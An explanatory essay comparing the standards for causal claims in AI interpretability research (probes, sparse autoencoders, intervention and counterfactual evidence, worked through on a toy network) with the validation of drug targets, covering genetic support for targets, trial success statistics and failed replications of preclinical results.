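# Evidence standards for causal claims in interpretability, with lessons from drug target validation

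## Why a correlation inside a network does not show a cause

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. The numbers in that chain are set during training rather than by hand, through many small adjustments that fit the network to data. Developers can inspect every number in a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants, and still be unable to explain why it refused one request and granted another.

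Researchers trying to explain a model's behaviour usually start with something that correlates with it, such as an internal quantity that is high whenever the model refuses. They often then conclude, without further evidence, that the quantity makes the model refuse. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that researchers in the field commonly mistake hypotheses for conclusions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried to measure this problem by comparing the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims can be read as stronger than the method supports. That count depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" as causal, which the writers may not have intended, and Joshi and colleagues blame an unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings.

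### What researchers find inside a network

An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that a network computes internally while processing an input. A single activation in a language model often has no single meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that individual units tend to respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. Researchers therefore also study directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of activations (0.6 times one unit plus 0.8 times another, for example) that may each represent one concept. Reporting an activation, or the strength of a direction, only describes what the network computed on some input.

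A feature is a direction or unit that somebody claims represents one concept, but papers define the term differently. The definition Barez and colleagues give requires a feature both to predict the concept and to matter causally for it, so calling something a feature in this sense is already a causal claim. Joshi and colleagues apply the word to any subspace of the activations, meaningful or not.

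Researchers identify many features with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A researcher might record activations on sentences labelled true or false, fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups, and then test it on new sentences. High accuracy is evidence that the information is present at that point in the network in a form the classifier can use.

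A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to reconstruct activations accurately as a sum of as few features as possible from a large learned dictionary. A person or another model then names each feature after looking at the texts on which it is most active. If the name also predicts where the feature will be active in new text, it is a good description of when the feature appears, but this does not show that the network uses the feature. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes sparse autoencoders as correlational. Joshi and colleagues also stress that different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so a low reconstruction error does not show that the network "has" one set of features rather than another.

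A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a task. Researchers usually find circuits by disturbing parts of the network and watching the output. This gives causal evidence that disturbing those parts changes the behaviour on the prompts tested, but it does not show that the circuit is the only one that could carry out the task.

### A network small enough to check

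In a real model nobody knows the right answer in advance, which makes it hard to see where a method goes wrong. A tiny network avoids the problem. It takes an input x, which is either −1 or +1, computes three internal units, and produces an output y:

h1 = x, h2 = x, h3 = 0

y = h1 + 2·h3

| x | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The example comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, who number the units in a different order and let x be any number. The output y always equals the input x, and h1 carries x to the output. Unit h2 holds a second copy of x, but Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected because setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged. They call h3 dormant because it never varies on the inputs the network receives, yet setting it to 1 would raise y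 by 2.

Suppose a researcher who cannot see these formulas trains a probe on h2 and finds that it reads x perfectly. A probe on h1 does equally well, and both units correlate perfectly with y. Training one probe on both units and comparing their weights does not help. With weights a and b, the probe's reading is a·h1 + b·h2 = (a + b)·x, which depends only on the sum of the weights, so moving all the weight from h1 to h2 leaves the readings unchanged. More data would not help either, because h1 and h2 are equal on every input. The correlation between h2 and y is real, but it exists because x drives both, a pattern statisticians call confounding.

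A unit can also affect the output without correlating with it. Unit h3 is constant, so it correlates with nothing and a correlational search will miss it, but changing h3 moves the output twice as far as changing h1 by the same amount.

Training does not remove copies of information that a network does not use, and the architecture of common language models leaves plenty of room for them. Makelov and colleagues point to a layer in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, that computes 3,072 activations and then compresses them into 768 numbers. The compression discards at least 2,304 dimensions of that space, three quarters of the total. A probe can therefore read information in those dimensions that never reaches the rest of the network.

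The confounder can also be just one part of the input. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe that identifies grammatical categories from a language model's activations with 85% accuracy. This accuracy doesn't show that the model encodes grammatical category, because particular words tend to belong to particular categories and the probe may only be detecting which word is present.

An unused copy can mislead even a researcher who runs an experiment. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes a case very close to h1 and h2, in which a model holds two copies of the same information about sentence structure. The probe learns to read one copy, while the model uses the other. Altering the copy that the probe found then has no effect on the model's output, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model does not use sentence structure at all.

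The toy network is artificial in that its units have clean roles only because the description treats h1, h2 and h3 as the natural parts. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the three axes gives an equally valid description in which a mixture of units has the role of h1. In a real model, some descriptions are better justified than others because the architecture separates components.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

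Telling h1 from h2 requires answering a different type of question. The standard way to sort such questions is the ladder of causation, which *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) credits to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie. It has three levels, and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives a medical example of each. Association concerns what we can learn about one thing by observing another, such as what we can learn about a disease from a symptom. Intervention concerns what happens when somebody acts, such as whether my headache will go if I take an aspirin. Counterfactuals concern a particular case that has already happened, such as whether the aspirin stopped my headache.

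Joshi and colleagues carry the levels over to interpretability, with refusal as their example.

- **Association:** do certain activations go along with refusal? A yes means that refusal is decodable from them, and no more than that.
- **Intervention:** does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? A yes means that this change has this effect under the conditions tested. It does not make the activations *the* refusal mechanism, and it leaves open what would happen on new kinds of prompt.
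- **Counterfactual:** on this particular prompt, where a user tricked the model into complying, would a different activation have led it to refuse? A yes holds for that one run.

Evidence from one level does not settle a question on the level above, as Pearl's notation shows for the first two levels. P(y = +1 | h2 = +1) is how often the output is +1 among the cases where h2 *happens* to be +1, and P(y = +1 | do(h2 = +1)) is how often it is +1 when somebody *sets* h2 to +1. If the toy network receives both inputs equally often, the first probability is 1 and the second is one half, because y follows x regardless of how h2 is set. For h1, both probabilities are 1. The two units therefore have the same association with y, but intervening on them distinguishes them.

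Mueller and colleagues calculate the size of such an effect by taking some measure of the output with the component at its natural value and subtracting the same measure with the component set to another value. When x = +1, changing h1 to −1 changes the output from +1 to −1, so the effect is 2. The same change to h2 has an effect of 0.

Counterfactuals require the most knowledge of the system. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that in Pearl's framework they need a fully specified causal model. For the toy network, the two formulas are that model, so counterfactuals are easy to work out. In a large model, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see exactly what that change would have done. A doctor cannot do this with a patient. But the hard question is usually about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised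 the request as harmful. To answer that, the researcher must first establish which activations amount to recognising harm and which others should stay fixed.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

"This component causes that behaviour" can mean several things, and an experiment that supports one of them may provide no evidence about the others. A component is necessary if removing it changes the behaviour, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour with the rest of the network disabled or held neutral. These two conditions resemble the philosopher David Lewis's account of causal dependence, in which the effect would occur if the cause did and would not occur if the cause did not. Mueller and colleagues take this account as their starting point.

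Barez and colleagues turn both ideas into scores. Let M be a measure of how strongly the behaviour appears, averaged over many prompts.

necessity = 1 − (M with the component removed) / (M in the intact network)

sufficiency = (M with only the component active) / (M in the intact network)

A score near 1 is high in both cases. "Removed" and "inactive" mean that a reference value has replaced the activations, and the choice of value can affect the result.

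The two scores can disagree. If either of two routes through a network can produce the same answer, each route is sufficient and neither is necessary. A component that only passes on what others have computed may be necessary, yet produce nothing when those others are disabled. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the counterfactual level, because saying that the output *would have been different* without the component is a claim about a particular input. An average over prompts is weaker evidence, because removing a component could strengthen the behaviour on some prompts and weaken it on others, leaving the average unchanged.

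Damage to almost any large part of a language model will disturb refusal, because it disturbs everything. A change in refusal is therefore weak evidence of a cause unless the intervention is specific, meaning that it changes the claimed behaviour much more than other behaviours, and more than a matched control does. A matched control is an intervention of the same kind and size that carries no information about the concept under test. Barez and colleagues score specificity as the absolute effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the absolute effects on the target and a set of comparison behaviours. If an edit moves refusal by 0.6 and two other behaviours by 0.1 each, its specificity is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. An edit with a hundredth of those effects would also score 0.75, so the ratio means little without the size of the effect. The score also depends on which comparison behaviours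 the researcher includes. In their protocol for necessity and sufficiency, they ask for a comparison with randomly chosen components of matched size, which shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the network at all.

### How drug development tests its causal claims

Medicine has the same problem, with higher stakes. A protein may be abundant in patients because it drives their disease or because the disease raises its level, and there is little point in blocking the protein unless it drives the disease. A drug target is the molecule, usually a protein, that a drug is meant to act on, and an indication is the disease or condition the drug is meant to treat. Statins, for example, act on an enzyme that the body needs to make cholesterol, and high cholesterol is one of their indications. Because developers may try one target against several diseases, analysts often count target–indication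 pairs.

In preclinical work, researchers test the idea and candidate drugs in cells and animals. They then run trials in people. Phase I trials are small and mainly test safety and dose. Phase II trials check for the first signs that the drug works in patients, and phase III trials test its benefit in larger groups, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug for sale.

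Every clinical programme starts because somebody believes its target is worth pursuing, but only about 10% of programmes eventually win approval (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024, *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*). In the paper's own data, 13,022 target–indication pairs had reached at least phase I, 7,223 at least phase II and 2,184 at least phase III. Some of these programmes were still running, so not all of the drop is failure.

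For interpretability, the useful part of this history is the record that the failures left. Drug developers can check, across thousands of programmes, which early evidence was followed by success. Minikel and colleagues did this for human genetic evidence by dividing the success rate of programmes that had it by the rate of those that did not, a ratio known as relative success. Experiments are easier in interpretability, because researchers can set any activation in the system they care about, whereas drug developers must begin with cells and mice. But interpretability researchers have no comparable record of how past claims turned out, and the schemes some of them have proposed for grading evidence rest on argument rather than on past results.

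## Which genetic evidence predicts that a drug will succeed

Some people inherit a version of a gene that makes less of its protein, or a form that barely works. If these people get a disease less often than others, a drug that blocks the protein may help against it. The 2026 essay *Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?* describes the best-known case, the gene PCSK9. People with certain rare mutations in PCSK9 have extremely low LDL cholesterol and much less coronary artery disease, and doctors can now prescribe drugs that block its protein.

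This is better evidence than an unusual protein level in patients. People carry their variants from conception, so the disease cannot have caused them. But the evidence can still point to the wrong gene. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to occur together, and a variant that does nothing can correlate with a disease almost as well as the harmful one beside it. The harmless variant is like h2 in the toy network, which carried a copy of the input that the output never used.

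The risk of picking the wrong gene depends on the kind of study. A Mendelian disease can be caused by a fault in a single gene, and researchers usually know which one. OMIM (Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man) is a curated database of links between genes and these diseases. A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, compares the DNA of many people to find variants that are more common in those with a disease. These variants point to a region of DNA, and researchers must then infer the gene. That is hard because around 90% of the variants lie outside protein-coding DNA, according to *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* (Ji, Kerrebijn and colleagues, 2026).

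### Counting successes with and without genetic support

The basic study design has changed little since Nelson, Tipney and colleagues (2015) used it in *The support of human genetic evidence for approved drug indications*. Analysts take target–indication pairs from a database of drug programmes and note the furthest phase each pair reached. Separately, they list reported links between genes and traits. A pair has genetic support if the gene for the drug's target is linked to the indication or to a similar enough trait.

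Minikel and colleagues drew 29,476 target–indication pairs from Pharmaprojects, a commercial database owned by Citeline, and compared them with 81,939 gene–trait pairs. They scored the similarity of each indication and trait from 0 to 1, using their positions in a standard medical vocabulary, and counted 0.8 or above as a match. By this rule, 2,166 of the target–indication pairs, or 7.3%, had genetic support.

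A small table is enough for the comparison. In an invented example, 1,000 programmes enter phase I, and 100 of them have genetic support.

| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic support | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| No genetic support | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All programmes | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The first two rows give the relative success:

relative success = (26/100) / (90/900) = 0.26 / 0.10 = 2.6

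Somebody deciding whether to fund a programme may want to know how far genetic support should move an existing estimate of its chances. The likelihood ratio answers this. It compares how common support is among successes with how common it is among failures:

likelihood ratio = (26/116) / (74/884) = 0.224 / 0.084 ≈ 2.7

The likelihood ratio multiplies the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Before considering genetics, the odds for a programme in the table are 116/884, or 0.131. Multiplying by 2.68 gives 0.351, which is a 26% chance of approval and matches the first row. A lack of genetic support has its own likelihood ratio, (90/116) / (810/884), or about 0.85. It lowers the chance of approval only from 11.6% to 10%, a much smaller change than support makes.

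The likelihood ratio also works for a programme that starts from a different estimate. If the programme has a 30% chance of success based on other evidence, the ratio raises its odds from 0.43 to 1.15 and its chance to 53%. Multiplying 30% by the relative success instead would give 78%, which is too high, and multiplying 40% would give an impossible 104%. Using the likelihood ratio assumes that the genetic evidence is new information. If the 30% estimate already accounts for that evidence, applying the ratio counts it twice.

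Some studies instead report an odds ratio, which divides the odds in the first row by the odds in the second. Here it is (26/74) / (90/810), or about 3.2, while the relative success for the same programmes is 2.6. Comparing an odds ratio from one study with a relative success from another can therefore suggest a difference that doesn't exist.

### From a factor of two to a factor of 2.6

Nelson and colleagues found genetic support for 2.0% of target–indication pairs at the preclinical stage and for 8.2% of those with approved drugs. They estimated that choosing genetically supported targets could double the success rate in clinical development. Mendelian evidence was associated with slightly higher relative success than GWAS evidence (2.2 against 1.8), but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

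An estimate like this, made from existing data, could reflect the analysts' choices as much as the biology. King, Davis and Degner (2019), at the drug company AbbVie, tested it on later events in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*. They kept the labels of genetic support that Nelson's team had assigned from 2013 data and checked which of the 5,513 pairs they could follow had advanced between 2013 and 2018. Mendelian support still predicted which programmes would move from phase II to phase III. GWAS support did not, and its estimated association with that step was negative.

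King and colleagues then kept only the GWAS variants that people almost always inherit together with a variant likely to damage a protein. A protein-damaging variant identifies the affected gene much more directly than a variant in the DNA between genes. With this restriction and all the data up to 2018, GWAS evidence predicted drug success nearly as well as Mendelian evidence. GWAS evidence may therefore have done worse in the earlier tests largely because it was unclear which gene each variant affects.

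Minikel and colleagues, including two researchers from the 2015 study, used a decade of new genetic data and found a relative success of 2.6 from phase I to launch (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 3.0). For evidence from OMIM, it was 3.7. Among GWAS links, relative success rose with confidence that the right gene had been identified. A variant's effect size, population frequency and year of discovery made no detectable difference.

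Genetic support makes the least difference in phase I, as expected, because that phase mainly tests safety. A gene's role in causing a disease gives little information about a drug's safety, but it helps predict whether the drug will work. Relative success was 1.08 from phase I to phase II, 1.57 from phase II to phase III and 1.28 from phase III to launch. (These don't multiply to 2.6 because each calculation leaves out a different set of unfinished programmes.)

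Genetic support helped most in blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases, where relative success was above 3. It was less useful where many drugs relieve symptoms. Minikel and colleagues could not classify drugs by whether they treat causes or symptoms, so they used a proxy based on how many unrelated conditions a target's approved drugs treat. Targets with many such conditions, such as those of painkillers, are more likely to manage symptoms, and they had genetic support less often. A protein that carries pain signals can be an excellent target without causing any of the diseases that produce the pain, which is another reason to treat missing genetic support as only weak evidence against a target.

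### Why the right gene matters more than a large effect

A gene with a large effect on a disease in GWAS is no better a target than one with a small effect. GWAS measures the effect of a variant, which depends on how much the variant changes the protein as well as on how much the protein affects the disease. A variant that lowers a protein's level by 2% will barely change anybody's risk, even if a drug that removes most of the protein would change it a lot.

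*The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (Tsepilov, Suveges et al., 2026), a study from the research consortium Open Targets, gives two examples of successful drug targets supported by variants with modest effects. The first is PCSK9, which has rare mutations with large effects and also a common variant nearby with only a modest effect on coronary artery disease. Either would have led researchers to PCSK9. The second is GLP1R, the target of drugs that are now among the most successful in metabolic medicine. Its only genetic support in the study's data comes from modest effects of variants outside the coding part of the gene.

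The analysis covered 100,526 GWAS and found a relative success of 2.76, or an odds ratio of 3.62. Variants that alter a protein had an odds ratio of 6.0, compared with 3.1 for other variants. Rare variants had an odds ratio of 7.0, compared with 3.4 for common ones. Large effects had an odds ratio of 4.6, compared with 3.5 for small ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate benefit from large effects, but the evidence that identifying the gene correctly helps is much clearer.

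Tsepilov and colleagues assigned variants to genes with a model trained on known causal genes, some of which they took from advanced clinical trials. The model may have learned partly what successful drug targets look like, in which case some of its agreement with drug approvals is circular and the study's results may be inflated. This problem does not affect the databases of rare diseases, which are largely independent of GWAS and had relative success of 3.2 to 3.5 in the same study.

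Ji and colleagues directly tested which way of assigning genes to GWAS variants best separated launched drugs from failures, using 992 target–indication pairs in which the target lay near a variant for the disease. The model that Open Targets uses to assign variants to genes had an odds ratio of 3.40. Picking the gene closest to the variant had an odds ratio of 3.76, so the model did no better than this simple rule. Drug developers may historically have favoured nearby genes, which would inflate the rule's odds ratio, although Ji and colleagues tried to correct for this by adjusting for each target's popularity.

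A third method looked for variants that seem to affect both the risk of a disease and how strongly cells express a gene, which suggests that the variant causes the disease through that gene. This evidence didn't predict approval (odds ratio 0.90), even though it supplies a mechanism and the nearest-gene rule does not. When the method chose a gene other than the nearest one, only one of its 34 choices had become the target of a launched drug. Ji and colleagues suggest that natural selection removes large changes in activity from the most important genes, so studies of gene activity tend to detect the less important ones. Nobody could have foreseen this failure from the method alone, without a record of which drugs succeeded.

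A drug's success also depends on how much else its target gene affects, not only on confidence in the gene. Tsepilov and colleagues found lower success for targets whose genes had links to ten or more diseases than for those with five or fewer. The most successful group had protein-altering variants and links to between two and five areas of medicine, with a relative success of 4.8. Tsepilov and colleagues chose this combination using the same approvals they scored it on, so the figure will probably be lower on new data. King and colleagues had earlier found that targets with genetic links only to very different diseases did worse than targets with no known links. Side effects could plausibly explain both findings.

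### The same evidence against other trial data

Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Minikel's analysis as open software in *ct-validation*. They used a different disease vocabulary and matched the terms automatically, but kept Minikel's genetic and drug data. Their estimates for the three steps between phases were within 1.4% of Minikel's. This shows that the result holds in a new implementation, but it is a weaker test than King's because the genetic evidence and the outcomes stayed the same.

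They then replaced Citeline's curated records of drug programmes with a pool of public drug and trial databases. The table gives relative success from phase I to approval with each dataset, for three sources of genetic evidence. ClinVar lists variants that cause disease, many of them Mendelian, and the GWAS Catalog collects published GWAS results. Open Targets combines several kinds of evidence.

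| Genetic evidence | Citeline records | Pooled public data |
|---|---|---|
| ClinVar | 4.39 | 1.18 |
| Open Targets | 2.92 | 1.54 |
| GWAS Catalog | 1.94 | 1.64 |
| All sources combined | 2.65 | 1.52 |

Of the three sources, ClinVar is far ahead and the GWAS Catalog is last with Citeline's records, but the order reverses with the pooled data. Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal, because none of the confidence intervals overlap in the Citeline column and ClinVar's doesn't overlap the other two in the pooled column.

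The drop in relative success came from pooling public data, mostly the data linking drugs to indications. When Kostiuk and colleagues replaced only those data, switching from the Open Targets list to a broader collection called TrialPanorama, relative success fell from 2.09 to 1.55. Using public data did not in itself cause the drop, since a single curated public table from Open Targets gave a combined relative success of 2.92, slightly above Citeline's 2.65.

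Most of that fall comes from a higher base rate, the share of pairs that count as successes, which rose from 14% to 36% in the broader collection. When more than a third of ordinary programmes succeed, no group can succeed three times as often, because its success rate would exceed 100%. The odds ratio has no such ceiling, and it fell only from 2.53 to 2.25. If the odds ratio had stayed at 2.53, the higher base rate alone would have lowered relative success to about 1.6.

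A higher base rate does not explain the reversal, because it pushes every source's figure towards 1 but should not change their order. Kostiuk and colleagues offer no other explanation, though they say that pooling registries increases coverage but makes the data on indications less precise. The ranking from the curated data is more trustworthy, partly because Tsepilov and colleagues also found rare-disease evidence ahead of GWAS evidence when they used drug records that did not come from Citeline. But an analyst who had only the pooled table, with its narrow confidence intervals, would have concluded that ClinVar was the weakest of the three sources.

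### Relative success and yield

Relative success compares programmes that have already reached clinical trials. Yield is the chance that a gene picked from a list of genetic findings will lead to a drug, and it can be tiny even when relative success is high.

Minikel and colleagues worked out both sides of this for type 2 diabetes. Two large GWAS had raised the number of associated genes from 217 to 862. Among 12 targets with launched drugs, the number with genetic support went from five to seven, so the new findings did pick out real targets. The yields look very different:

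| Source of the gene | Genes | Targets of launched drugs | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendelian forms of diabetes | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Earlier GWAS | 217 | 1 | 0.46% |
| Later GWAS | 645 | 2 | 0.31% |

The four Mendelian genes also had support from the earlier GWAS, but they appear in the table only once, under the stronger evidence. Each GWAS row has only one or two successes, so the difference between 0.46% and 0.31% isn't meaningful. The gap between either figure and 21% is large enough to take seriously, though the data come from a single disease.

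The yield is only 0.31% partly because developers have never tried most of the genes as targets. Minikel and colleagues estimate that, across all diseases, only about 1.1% of the possible pairings of a gene with a genetically supported indication have reached clinical trials. Some of the proteins are also very hard to reach with a drug. Yield therefore depends on both the quality of the evidence and how much work has gone into following it up. A company choosing among thousands of genes still has to find the few worth testing.

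### How much the objections matter

Researchers found most of the genetic support in these studies after the drug programmes had begun. Success may have produced some of this evidence, because an effective drug draws attention to its target and curators may then be more likely to add the gene to OMIM. King and colleagues' test on later events is the best answer to this concern, since labels from 2013 cannot reflect approvals from 2016. The result also held after they removed targets that already had an approved drug for a similar disease. This answer applies only to Mendelian evidence, because GWAS evidence did not pass the test.

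Companies might also have pushed supported programmes forward because they believed in genetics. In *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify the stated reasons for stopping 28,561 trials early. Trials that stopped because the drug did not seem to work were less likely to have genetic support, with an odds ratio of 0.61. Trials that stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic showed no such link. We would expect this pattern if genetic support tracks whether a drug works.

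Their finding that trials stopped for low enrolment also had less genetic support fits less well, because enrolment should have nothing to do with biology. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues suspect that some sponsors had lost faith in the drug and gave a more neutral reason. If so, confidence in a programme influences which trials finish and could account for some of the measured advantage of genetic support.

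Nobody has yet measured what happens when companies choose targets because of genetic evidence. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* (2023), a review of methods for using genetic variants to estimate a drug's likely effects, describes the size of the benefit from choosing targets this way as unclear. Measuring it will take time, because in programmes that did start from a genetic finding, the first trial came an average of 13 years after the finding, and approval an average of 21 years after it.

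Minikel's analysis matches diseases crudely. *Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?* gives examples from the published data. Acute coronary syndrome and heart attack have a similarity score of 0.733, below the cutoff, so genetic evidence for one does not count as support for the other. As a result, the analysis treats PCSK9 as an unsupported target for acute coronary syndrome. Melanoma and phaeochromocytoma, a tumour of the adrenal gland, score 0.805 and count as a match. The data also list the target of statins as a success three times, under three names for nearly the same condition.

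A reader's reply below the essay argues that most such errors make the effect look smaller than it is. This is right for errors that affect successes and failures equally, because they mix supported and unsupported programmes and bring the two success rates closer together. As this predicts, Kostiuk and colleagues found a higher relative success with stricter matching, though with fewer supported pairs. Analysts can still influence the result through their choice of cutoff, and King and colleagues found that Nelson's GWAS estimate depended heavily on it.

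Duplicate entries for a well-supported success can raise the estimate, and they make the confidence interval too narrow because they are not independent. Ji and colleagues checked for this by grouping related indications under the same medical specialty. The odds ratio for the nearest gene fell from 3.76 to 3.29, so duplicates may add to the signal but don't explain it.

Finally, these studies do not account for the direction of an effect. If a mutation that disables a protein causes a disease, a drug that blocks the same protein will probably make the disease worse, yet it would still count as genetically supported. Including such programmes should lower the success rate of the supported group, so the benefit of genetic evidence that matches the drug's direction of effect may be larger than a factor of 2.6.

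Strong evidence that a gene affects a disease can leave open whether a drug should activate or inhibit the gene's protein, and this is difficult to predict from genetics. Chen, Duffy and colleagues (2025) tried to do so for specific diseases in *Genetic evidence informs the direction of therapeutic modulation in drug development*. They scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Only 541 of their 47,822 gene–disease pairs had strong genetic associations. A model that ignored the disease and used general facts about the gene and its protein scored 0.85 at predicting whether drugs activate or inhibit that protein.

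### What carries over to interpretability

The closest parallel to a GWAS finding is a direction found by a probe. Both correlate with the outcome of interest, and both may be close to the true cause without being it. Drugs were more likely to succeed when researchers were more confident that they had identified the causal gene, but not clearly more likely to succeed when the variant had a larger effect. The comparison is only an analogy, but effect sizes in a network also need careful interpretation, because the effect of an intervention depends on its strength as well as on what the component does. A large change in refusal after a very strong intervention may therefore be weaker evidence than a small change that a matched control does not produce.

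The reversal between ClinVar and the GWAS Catalog suggests that rankings of interpretability methods could also depend on how researchers score behaviour. One team might count an answer as a refusal whenever it contains a stock apology, and another only when it contains nothing harmful. The two definitions give different base rates, and a method of finding components could rank first under one and last under the other. Researchers who compare methods should fix the definition before they see the results, then check whether the ranking holds under a second reasonable definition.

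## Why laboratory evidence for drug targets often fails

Every drug that enters human trials has already worked in some laboratory model of the disease, such as a mouse or cells in a dish, and most of these drugs go on to fail. *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome* (Heilbron, Mozaffari and colleagues, 2021) reports that 51% of phase II trials between 2005 and 2015 missed their main objective. At the drug company AstraZeneca between 2005 and 2010, lack of efficacy in patients accounted for 57% of the projects closed in phase IIa, the earlier part of phase II, and 88% of those closed in phase IIb.

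Laboratory evidence can mislead in at least four ways. The original result may not recur when somebody repeats the experiment. The drug may work, but through a protein other than its supposed target. The cells or animals tested may differ from patients in a way that matters. Or the drug may improve a measurement, such as a cholesterol level, without improving anybody's health.

### Results that other laboratories cannot reproduce

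Drug companies take many of their ideas from academic papers, and they often repeat the key experiments before spending heavily on a target. Begley and Ellis (2012), in *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research*, describe a decade of such checks at the biotechnology company Amgen, where Begley had worked. Amgen's scientists tried to confirm 53 landmark cancer papers and succeeded with six, or 11%. When they could not confirm a result, they tried to contact the original researchers, exchange materials and repeat the experiment under those researchers' direction, occasionally in the original laboratory.

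The 11% is not an estimate for cancer research as a whole, because Amgen deliberately picked papers that reported something completely new, and such claims are more likely to be wrong. The company's scientists also tested the findings in additional models, and counted a paper as "non-reproduced" if its findings were not robust enough to drive a drug programme. Some of the 47 failures may therefore be real effects that a drug developer cannot use because they occur only in one cell line or one strain of mouse.

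Begley and Ellis cite a similar figure from Bayer, whose scientists reviewed 67 projects, most of them in cancer, and found that only about a quarter of published findings held up well enough for projects to continue. Exact repeats of the published procedures also failed, so changes of cell line or test format did not explain the failures. Results were no more reproducible when they came from prestigious journals or when several independent groups had published them, although a review of only 67 projects could have missed a modest advantage for either.

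Citation counts were no better a guide to which findings would hold up. Among the Amgen papers from the most prestigious journals, those that failed had 248 citations on average and those that held up had 231. In the next tier of journals, the averages were 169 and 13. These averages are rough because only six papers held up across both tiers. Still, some of the failed papers had led to hundreds of others that built on the finding without trying to confirm it.

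Outsiders could not check either company's figures. *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*, the paper that launched a public replication project, criticizes both companies for not reporting which effects they investigated, how they chose them, their methods or their data. Without those details, no one else can tell whether a particular failure was due to the original experiment or the repeat.

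The public project planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers, and reviewers had to approve each protocol before laboratory work began. It completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Poor reporting was one of the obstacles. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were publicly accessible for only four of the 193 experiments.

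The results appeared in a companion paper by Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*. Of 97 positive effects that the original papers had reported as numbers, 43% were statistically significant in the same direction when repeated. If the original estimates had been accurate, about 87% should have been. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the original papers. A real effect can shrink this much, because researchers who run several experiments and publish the most impressive one will overstate it. The 50 completed experiments may not represent the full 193, since the project could finish only those for which it obtained the necessary materials and information.

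Begley and Ellis noticed that the researchers behind the reproducible papers had paid close attention to controls, reagents, their own potential bias and the complete set of data. The other researchers often knew which samples had been treated when they analysed the results, and they frequently presented a single experiment. Begley and Ellis give no counts, so this is an impression, though one from people who saw the repeats first-hand.

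### Drugs that work through the wrong target

A reproducible result can still have the wrong explanation. More than a dozen papers reported that cancer cells need a protein called MELK to grow. Many of them relied on RNA interference, which lowers the amount of a protein by destroying the RNA message that cells use to make it, but often destroys other messages as well. Companies nevertheless developed drugs to inhibit MELK, and sponsors launched four clinical trials of one of them, OTS167. *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials* (Lin, Giuliano and colleagues, 2017) then tested the idea with a more precise tool. CRISPR cuts a chosen gene, and the cell's faulty repair of the cut usually disables the gene.

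Disabling MELK made no difference to growth. In a melanoma cell line, the edited cells doubled every 16.8 hours, compared with 16.9 hours for control cells cut at a harmless stretch of DNA. A null result could mean that the editing had failed, so Lin and colleagues added a positive control. They mixed edited and unedited cells from seven breast cancer lines and tracked the share of edited cells over time. Cutting genes that every cell needs to copy its DNA reduced that share between 5-fold and 100-fold. Cutting MELK never reduced it by more than 2.5-fold, and in six of the seven lines at least one harmless cut reduced it more than any MELK cut did.

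They then tested the drug, OTS167. If it stops cancer cells by blocking MELK, it should do nothing to cells without working MELK. In one breast cancer line, the concentration that cut growth by half averaged 10 nanomolar in cells with the MELK gene intact and 11 nanomolar in cells with the gene disrupted. The drug must therefore stop cancer cells by acting on something else.

In 2019 the same laboratory applied this test to ten drugs with six supposed targets. According to GEN's *Some cancer drugs work in unknown off target ways*, most of the drugs did not work by blocking their reported target proteins. The medical news site MDedge quotes the paper's stronger claim that all ten killed cells independently of their targets in every edited cell line. One of them, PAC-1, was in three clinical trials as an activator of caspase-3, a protein that helps carry out cell death, but it killed cells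 that lacked caspase-3.

The team also found the real target of one drug, OTS964, which its developers had designed to block a protein called PBK. When the team exposed cancer cells to a very high concentration of the drug, the resistant cells that emerged had mutations in the gene for a different protein, CDK11, that stopped the drug from interacting with it. Researchers have since begun to use OTS964 as a CDK11 inhibitor, and *Targeting CDK11 in Rhabdoid Tumor of the Kidney* reports that it slowed that cancer in cells and prolonged the lives of mice. The 2019 study used long-established cell lines, which may depend on different proteins from patients' tumours, and ten drugs are too few to show how common the problem is.

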